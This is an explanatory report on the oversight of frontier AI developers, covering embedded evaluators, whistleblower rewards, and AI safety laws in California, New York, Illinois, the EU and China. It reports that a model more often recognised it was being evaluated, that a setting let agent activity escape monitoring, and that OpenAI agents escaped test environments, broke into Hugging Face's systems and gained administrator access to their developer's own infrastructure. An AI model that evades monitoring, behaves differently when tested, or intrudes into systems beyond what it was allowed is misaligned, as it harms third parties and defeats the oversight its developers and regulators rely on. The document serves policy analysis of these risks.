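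Employees have good reason to stay quiet. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person was fired, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Legal protection often does little to make up for this. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned retaliation against people who report fraud at public companies, but the law professor Richard Moberly found that employees won only 3.6% of the complaints that federal investigators decided in its first three years. Some complaints may have been weak, and others failed on technicalities, such as a missed deadline in a short filing window.

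Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive up to 30% of the money recovered. The law often applies in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in industries where such rewards were not generally available. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

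The car industry has a similar reward. In 2016 Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, told NHTSA that the company had been slow to recall cars with faulty engines. Hyundai fired him. In 2021 NHTSA paid him more than $24 million, which was 30% of the cash it had collected in penalties from Hyundai and its affiliate Kia.

This kind of reward is a share of the fine, so its size depends on how large the fine can be. If a law caps fines at $1 million, a 30% reward is at most $300,000, which may not persuade a highly paid engineer to risk a career. A low cap therefore limits what rewards could add to the legal protection that some AI employees now have.

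### Embedded assessors at AI companies

AI developers have begun to allow embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because the company may already have been using the model internally for a long time. It adds that the danger also depends on how well the company supervises the model.

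A model may also detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that during one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. An assessor who can examine earlier versions and records of ordinary use is more likely to notice such changes.

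In the first trial, in March 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to test the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. METR found that changing a single software setting could let an agent's activity largely escape monitoring. This flaw would have been very hard to find without knowing Anthropic's internal systems. METR also found a bug that left some activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day.

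In July and August, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had planned for two days and went back twice to fill gaps in the evidence, but they still could not question the model involved. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

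The resulting arrangements differ considerably. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access in October. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to an employee's, for six people with company equipment and desks | Limited to what each agreed project covers |
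| Scope | Anthropic's risk assessments and safety practices | Alignment (whether models behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring |
| Length | Ongoing | Pilots, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| Redaction | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | METR's November report appeared a week after its work ended | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
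| Money and conflicts of interest | METR took no payment for its November report, but had free use of Anthropic's models | Assessors disclose conflicts and observe cooling-off periods |
| Who can end it | Anthropic can withdraw access | The pilots expire, and OpenAI decides whether to continue |

### What the assessors have been able to publish

METR's November report examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

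METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone who had read both versions could have known that the public statement, though not false, was close to misleading.

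However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide the full report. White wrote that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Publishing details of how to speed up AI research could increase the danger that METR is studying. That is a reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but not from a committee or regulator, which could read it in confidence, as bank supervisors read a bank's records.

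At OpenAI, the main dispute is about access. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but agreed that the pilot fell short of the pledge.

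Six people from Apollo Research are looking for signs that OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that an essential part of the agreement is Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without this right, readers might mistake a report with no findings for proof that there was no problem. By early December, Apollo was already saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to establish whether the models might act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

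### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic has compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, keeps examiners permanently at those with more than $500 billion in assets. Like METR's staff, these examiners can follow events as they happen, which makes it harder for a company to prepare a good impression for a visit. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees can still move an awkward conversation to a channel the assessors cannot see.

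The comparison with bank examiners is much weaker on authority. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. They have a legal right to see its records, and their agency can order the bank to change. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is no real check because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. It adds that METR has too few staff and strong social ties to AI companies, and would probably fail the independence rules for financial auditors.

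The Gujarat trial supports the argument about authority more than the one about social ties. The same audit firms became more truthful once plants could no longer choose or pay them, which suggests that incentives can matter more than who the auditors are. But the trial did not measure friendships, and friends may influence each other without payment.

METR took no fee for the November report, so it does well on payment by Gujarat's standards. But it needs access to unreleased models for its research, and a developer that disliked its findings could withdraw that access. Anthropic also chose METR as its assessor. Without random assignment like Gujarat's, a developer can pick an assessor it expects to be lenient. No one re-checks a sample of METR's work using the same evidence, either.

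Anthropic's other evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, which raises harder questions about funding and conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps its clients use Anthropic's models, so a damaging report could hurt its business. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Bank supervision offers one model, because the Comptroller's office sets the fees it charges banks, and a bank cannot lower them by asking for a more lenient examiner.

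Government examiners also vary in strictness. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) studied American banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners did. Examiners can also find problems without getting them fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

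METR has a clear advantage over bank examiners because it can publish its findings, while theirs are usually confidential. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers build on this with continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Assessors would decide what the reports say and state whether any redactions affect their conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the company's board and, as the system matures, to a government body if the board failed to act. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may refuse strict terms while the arrangement is voluntary.

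Random assignment would be hard to copy soon because only a few organisations can do this work, and an assessor new to a company needs time to understand its systems. Duflo and colleagues anticipated the need for this time and suggested that assignments in complex industries could last longer than a year.

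## What must frontier AI developers do before release?

METR and the other embedded assessors work inside AI companies by invitation. The law can require a developer to publish how it manages risks, test its models, report incidents, or get a regulator's permission before release. The main laws combine these duties differently, and only China's rules work much like a permit system.

| Law | Publish | Test | Report incidents | Get permission |
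|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Safety framework and a report at each release | Only what the developer's own framework promises | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 | No, but large developers must register |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | As in California, with the framework and a yearly audit from 2028 | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 | No, but large developers must register |
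| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | Summary of training data | Yes, for the most powerful models | "Without undue delay" | No, but the European Commission can order a model's withdrawal |
| China's rules on generative AI, since August 2023 | The model's name and filing number | Yes, with pass marks | Illegal content | Yes, in practice, for most public services |

### California: publish a plan and follow it

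The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. From January 2027 the state's technology department must recommend updates to these definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

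The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

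A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages internal deployment. But the law does not set the danger levels or the safeguards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

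SB 53 therefore contains no test that every model must pass. It makes a developer's own promises binding, which gives the developer a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer's framework promises two weeks of outside testing before each release. If the developer skips the testing, it breaks the law. If it first rewrites the framework to promise outside testing "where appropriate", it only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The change may be embarrassing, but the state has no power under SB 53 to reject it.

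When releasing a model, a developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, the report that most leading developers already publish at release, can satisfy this requirement. The developer may publish the report with the model, so outsiders are not guaranteed any time to examine it before release.

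A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot see the summaries.

### What counts as an incident in California

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

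The definition covers a loss of control over a model, or the theft of its weights (the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves), only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. A developer therefore does not have to report stolen weights if nobody has yet been hurt, although a warning would be most useful then.

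A developer must report a model that deceives it to undermine the developer's controls, even if nobody is injured. The duty applies if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer decides whether the increase is material, much as carmakers decided which disengagements to report.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

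SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or their superiors, and a large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This is a heavy burden for an employer, but few employees won their early cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which sets the same burden.

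The whistleblower protection covers fewer people than the bill's supporters had hoped. Legislators removed contractors, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. Whistleblowers receive no share of the penalty.

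SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but it faces no fine under the law for hiding one.

### The case for starting with disclosure

SB 53 does not require anyone to routinely check whether what developers publish is true. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but the law does not empower it to inspect a company, test a model or demand the evidence behind a framework. The Attorney General can sue over a false statement, but first needs a reason to suspect one, such as an employee's report or an accident. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from their published documents, though they must describe what they removed and keep the unredacted versions for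 five years.

Legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee called the result "very light-touch". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

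Supporters had practical reasons to accept a weaker law. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and then convened a group of experts to suggest another approach. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (July 2025), Senator Scott Wiener presented his new bill as building on the group's principle of "trust, but verify".

A state also has good reason to learn what developers do before it tells them what to do. Officials with little experience of frontier models might write a poor test, and developers would then work on passing it, much as carmakers had a reason to improve their disengagement counts. The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail. A legal duty to publish mainly affects the companies that publish least, and it keeps the others from quietly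 giving up the practice.

This is a reasonable case for disclosure as a first step, but it depends on someone verifying the disclosures later, as Gujarat's audits showed.

In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify AI systems, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone not on it from doing audits needed to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to a separate Californian regime. The two laws deal with who may do the auditing, and SB 53, as enacted, does not require a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

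### New York: registration without approval

New York's RAISE Act also started out stricter. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have judged that risk itself, so this was not a permit, but it would have made some releases illegal. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It dropped the ban, and most of its text followed California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that legislators had already removed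 a duty to hire outside auditors.

The Act improves on California's deadline by requiring a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it has. The second condition is meant to stop a company from delaying its determination to gain time, but a company might argue that the word "or" lets it wait. The Act defines an incident as narrowly as California does, so the shorter deadline will not increase the number of reports.

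New York also requires large developers to register. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. This requirement is weaker than a permit. The statement mainly identifies the company, its offices, its principal owners and its contacts, and the Act does not let the regulator refuse a registration because a model is dangerous, or cancel one later.

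The regulator can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, after a hearing, on a company that fails to register. A full year would cost the company $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The Attorney General might add a penalty of up to $1 million by arguing that the missing statement is a document the Act required the company to send. Neither penalty would stop the company from operating, so R, the business a firm loses with its permit, is zero in the condition for compliance set out at the start.

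The regulator's power to write rules may matter more than the register. The regulator can add reporting and publication requirements, such as on what happened after an incident, without going back to the legislature. Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). That would probably need a new law, because the extra powers the Act spells out concern information, not how a model is built.

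The office responsible, part of New York's Department of Financial Services, made its first full-time hire only in September 2026. It opened registration on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

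### Illinois: the first compulsory audits

Illinois became the first state to require audits, which California and New York had dropped, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). Registration and whistleblower protection begin on 1 January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents has no such delay. It runs only from when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, which avoids the ambiguity in New York's wording.

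The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act, plus any other material it reasonably needs, but the developer can require the auditor to read these materials on site. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that skips the audit or violates other main duties faces the same maximum penalties as in New York.

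The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks, release reports and honest statements. The auditor could catch a company that never ran a test it had promised, but could report full compliance if the company promised only a weak test in its framework and ran it. A different section of the Act covers incident reports, so the auditor would examine them only as far as the framework deals with incidents.

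Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Gujarat's old audit system had the same weakness, and fixing it took randomly assigned auditors, payment from a central fund and repeat measurements, none of which Illinois requires. Officials may also see less than the auditor does, because the developer can redact the copy they request. Still, the Act gives an outsider a legal reason to read the company's internal records, which neither California's law nor New York's does.

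### The European Union: test first, answer to the regulator later

The EU AI Act requires developers to test their most powerful models, regardless of what they have committed to in their own frameworks. Since August 2025, a company that places a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception.

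The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by having testers try to make it misbehave (adversarial testing). The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act sets no pass mark, so the developer is the first to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Developers that sign it agree to send a report on a model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time they release the model. In most cases they must also have independent evaluators test the model. Their deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed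 only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The Commission gained powers to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for supplying incomplete or misleading information, so it could punish an omission like Cruise's without first showing that the product was unsafe.

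A developer does not need the Commission's approval before release, so this is not a permit regime. But the Commission can threaten to cut off a developer's access to the European market, which gives it some of the same leverage as a regulator that can revoke a permit. It can use this leverage only after release, when it can still pull a hosted service from the market but cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

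The Commission prefers to talk with developers before using its stronger powers. Under the Act, it can open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before demanding information or ordering changes, and it can make any commitments the developer offers binding. Its guidelines of July 2025 also encouraged developers to cooperate informally while still training a model. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that regulators begin this way, as long as developers believe that the regulator will eventually use its stronger powers. By early December 2026, the Commission had held those powers for only four months, and it was not yet clear how readily it would use them.

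### China: filing as a permit

China requires providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Regulators have taken this category to include most general chatbots. Legally, a filing is a notification, but in practice the authorities can delay or reject it, and companies wait for it to be accepted before they launch. Baidu opened its Ernie chatbot to the general public on 31 August 2023, after receiving clearance.

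The provider first tests its model and sends the results to the provincial branch of the regulator, which reviews them before the national office does. Guidance from the national cybersecurity standards committee in February 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the test questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those that it should answer.

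The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were also testing models themselves at companies including ByteDance and Alibaba. This makes filing a false report riskier than in California, where nobody repeats a developer's tests. But the tests mainly concern a model's output, including whether it violates "core socialist values", discriminates or infringes someone's rights. A model could pass them and still be dangerously good at finding weaknesses in computer systems.

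The regulator had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024, including 238 accepted that year, and for 346 by the end of March 2025. An app built on a model that has already been through this process needs only a simpler registration with the provincial branch.

The 2023 rules set no fine of their own for an unregistered service. Authorities can issue a warning, suspend the service, apply penalties from data and cybersecurity laws, or have a foreign service blocked. In 2024, officials in Chongqing ordered a company to stop selling access to ChatGPT because the company had not done a security assessment. App stores also help enforce the rules. Apple removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store in August 2023, shortly before the rules took effect. A national campaign that began in April 2025 targeted unregistered services, among other things, and by June the regulator said it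 had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke various rules.

A company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in China does not have to file, so it can deploy a powerful model internally without any review under these rules. By contrast, a large developer covered by SB 53 must at least send California a summary of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risks.

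## Where have frontier AI developers escaped the rules or been accused of breaking them?

Until SB 53 took effect in January 2026, no American law required AI developers to publish anything about the severe risks of their models. Developers had promised to do so voluntarily, and the disputes of 2025 are about those promises. A company that broke one faced criticism but no penalty. In 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, and California sued OpenAI under older laws after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that attack, and it does not cover most of the models Anthropic released that year.

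### Late and missing system cards

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would publish a safety report for every significant new model. Most leading developers, including xAI, also signed commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These included publishing a safety framework and being open about how they applied it. Critics accused three companies of falling short in 2025:

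| Model | Released | Safety report | Developer's explanation | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | About three weeks later | The release was experimental | Broken voluntary promise |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card | It was not a frontier model | Disputed breach of a voluntary promise |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | About six weeks later | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities | Arguable breach of a general promise of openness |
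| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 | 28 August | With the release | A coding model would not be widely used as a general assistant | Alleged breach of xAI's own policy |

Google's explanation was weak because the company opened the "experimental" model to anyone with a free account within days, and calling a model experimental does not reduce how many people use it or what they can do with it.

OpenAI's explanation depended on which models the 2023 promises covered. They applied to models more powerful than those available at the time, which explicitly included GPT-4. GPT-4.1 was clearly better than GPT-4, but OpenAI compared it with its own newer, stronger reasoning models. On the wording alone, the critics had the better case. But a promise tied to the best models of 2023 would soon cover almost every new release, including many that added no new danger, so OpenAI's position was not absurd. A month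 later, it published some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a new web page.

The claim about Grok Code Fast 1 was easier to check because xAI had promised to meet a numerical limit. In its framework, then eight days old, xAI said its models would give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. The report on Grok Code Fast 1 gave a rate of more than 70%. xAI's explanation may justify a different limit for coding models, but the company released the model before setting one.

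### Would SB 53 have caught these releases?

A six-week delay like Grok 4's would now break SB 53's release-day deadline for frontier models. The other three cases are less clear.

Google's argument might still work in some cases. California's legal definition of deployment excludes any release made primarily to develop or evaluate the model. A company could call a public release an evaluation, much as Tesla sold unfinished driving software as a beta. A court would probably reject that claim for a model offered free to everyone, but a release to a few thousand selected customers would be a harder case.

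Under SB 53, OpenAI could no longer rely on its own definition of "frontier". A model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations, even if its developer sells a better one. xAI would have to follow the limit in its framework if its model was above that threshold.

The same threshold applies to Grok 4.5, which xAI released in July 2026. SB 53 required xAI to publish a report by release day only if training took more than 10^26 operations, in which case omitting it would have broken the law. Outside estimates put Grok 4 at roughly five times the threshold, so Grok 4.5 probably exceeded it too, but outsiders cannot confirm this without xAI's records.

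### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI was accused of breaking SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. That level meant OpenAI considered the model capable of helping someone cause serious harm through cyberattacks.

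The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had apparently released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards in its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The framework requires these safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, and they are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. OpenAI disputes the claim that it violated SB 53, the California law that requires a large developer to follow its own framework.

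OpenAI replied that the framework did not require the safeguards in this case because they were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them whenever a model had a high cyber rating. OpenAI conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the system card it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

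OpenAI's reading also depends on its judgement that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company said it had no definitive way to measure this, and it based its conclusion on substitute tests and a review of the results by internal experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on a benchmark of autonomous work. That lead makes OpenAI's conclusion hard to accept based on substitute tests alone, although a model can lead a benchmark and still be below a danger level.

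The Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. California has not announced any finding on the complaint.

### When a firm writes the rule it must obey

OpenAI wrote the requirement, decided what it meant, chose the tests and judged the results. Even if everyone involved acted honestly, they had a strong commercial reason to prefer the interpretation that let them release the model.

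Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, developers would have good reason to write clearly, because courts would hold them to the stricter reading of a vague promise. But developers might respond by promising less, which SB 53 allows. Courts might also hesitate to impose a penalty when the text reasonably supports two readings.

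SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about complying with a framework, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption covers only statements, so it does not excuse a failure to use the safeguards. But an ambiguous framework makes it easier to show that a mistaken claim of compliance was reasonable.

A developer must publish and justify a material change to its framework, but it can argue that merely clarifying what it had always meant changes nothing. Suppose a framework requires outside testing for "high-risk models". The developer rates a model as high-risk, skips the testing, and explains on release day that it had meant only models used in hospitals. The explanation has the same effect as an amendment, but outsiders learn of it too late to object.

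*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, defends letting companies design their own risk practices because they hold much of the technical expertise and a government that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work. These are good reasons to let OpenAI choose its safeguards, but not to let it decide whether it has used them. Under the report's approach, public bodies would verify companies' claims, but the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that a public body can verify little when a company's promise is unclear.

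Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, found the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. In November 2026, California published recommendations for stricter requirements. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set the baseline standards, which companies now set themselves. If the wording were disputed, state officials could then explain what it meant because they would have written it.

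### The attack that OpenAI did not have to report

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was far more serious than a dispute over a safeguard. According to California's later complaint, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part, and the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it did not know about the attack until Hugging Face contacted it days later. It announced the attack on 21 July.

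SB 53 did not require that announcement. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the attack fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules.

The attack did not meet SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far from catastrophic. The closest category was deception of the developer, which does not require injury. A prosecutor could argue that this category covers agents leaving a test environment and attacking another company. But OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether the risk had materially increased, and it could have said its agents got past weak controls without deceiving anybody.

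A reporting trigger that is easy to observe, like air bag deployment in NHTSA's crash reporting rules, would avoid this difficulty. The equivalent for AI would be a duty to report whenever an agent enters someone else's computer system without permission. An engineer could apply that test without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement. All three deserve some credit, since disclosure exposed them to lawsuits and bad publicity. But each company chose what to reveal and when, and outsiders could not tell whether other developers had kept escapes secret.

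### OpenAI asks for a wider law

On 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose such attacks. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potentially serious incidents. The Next Web describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to request changes to the law. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it.

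OpenAI proposed covering conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The proposal would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The word "could" might also cover near misses, which NHTSA has declined to collect for cars.

But the definition covers only harm to third parties. California alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents also compromised the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Such an incident would not meet OpenAI's definition, even though an agent that controls its developer's systems may be able to disable the monitoring that would reveal an attack on someone else. OpenAI separately asked for stronger security requirements to stop models from getting around internal controls. Those requirements would be useful for preventing such an incident, but they would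 not ensure that the state learns of one.

Even under a wider definition, a company cannot report something it has not noticed. OpenAI learned of the July attack from the victim, so a deadline counted from OpenAI's discovery would have started late. The proposed duty to monitor therefore matters at least as much as the duty to report. Requiring victims to notify the state would also help, because the regulator could compare their reports with the developer's.

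OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session. In September, Governor Newsom took up the problem in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited agents that had worked alone and together to defeat companies' security. The state's November recommendations again called for wider incident reporting, which suggests that legislators had not yet adopted it.

### California's lawsuit

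Since SB 53 was of little use, California turned to older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

The suit relies on two California laws that long predate frontier AI. The unfair-competition law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the nuisance law lets public officials ask a court to stop conduct that endangers the community. Neither depends on how much computation a model used or whether the company had released it, so the suit can allege a breach even though SB 53's reporting duty did not apply.

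The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI had said it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight. According to the state, the company deliberately left out or removed protections during experiments, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

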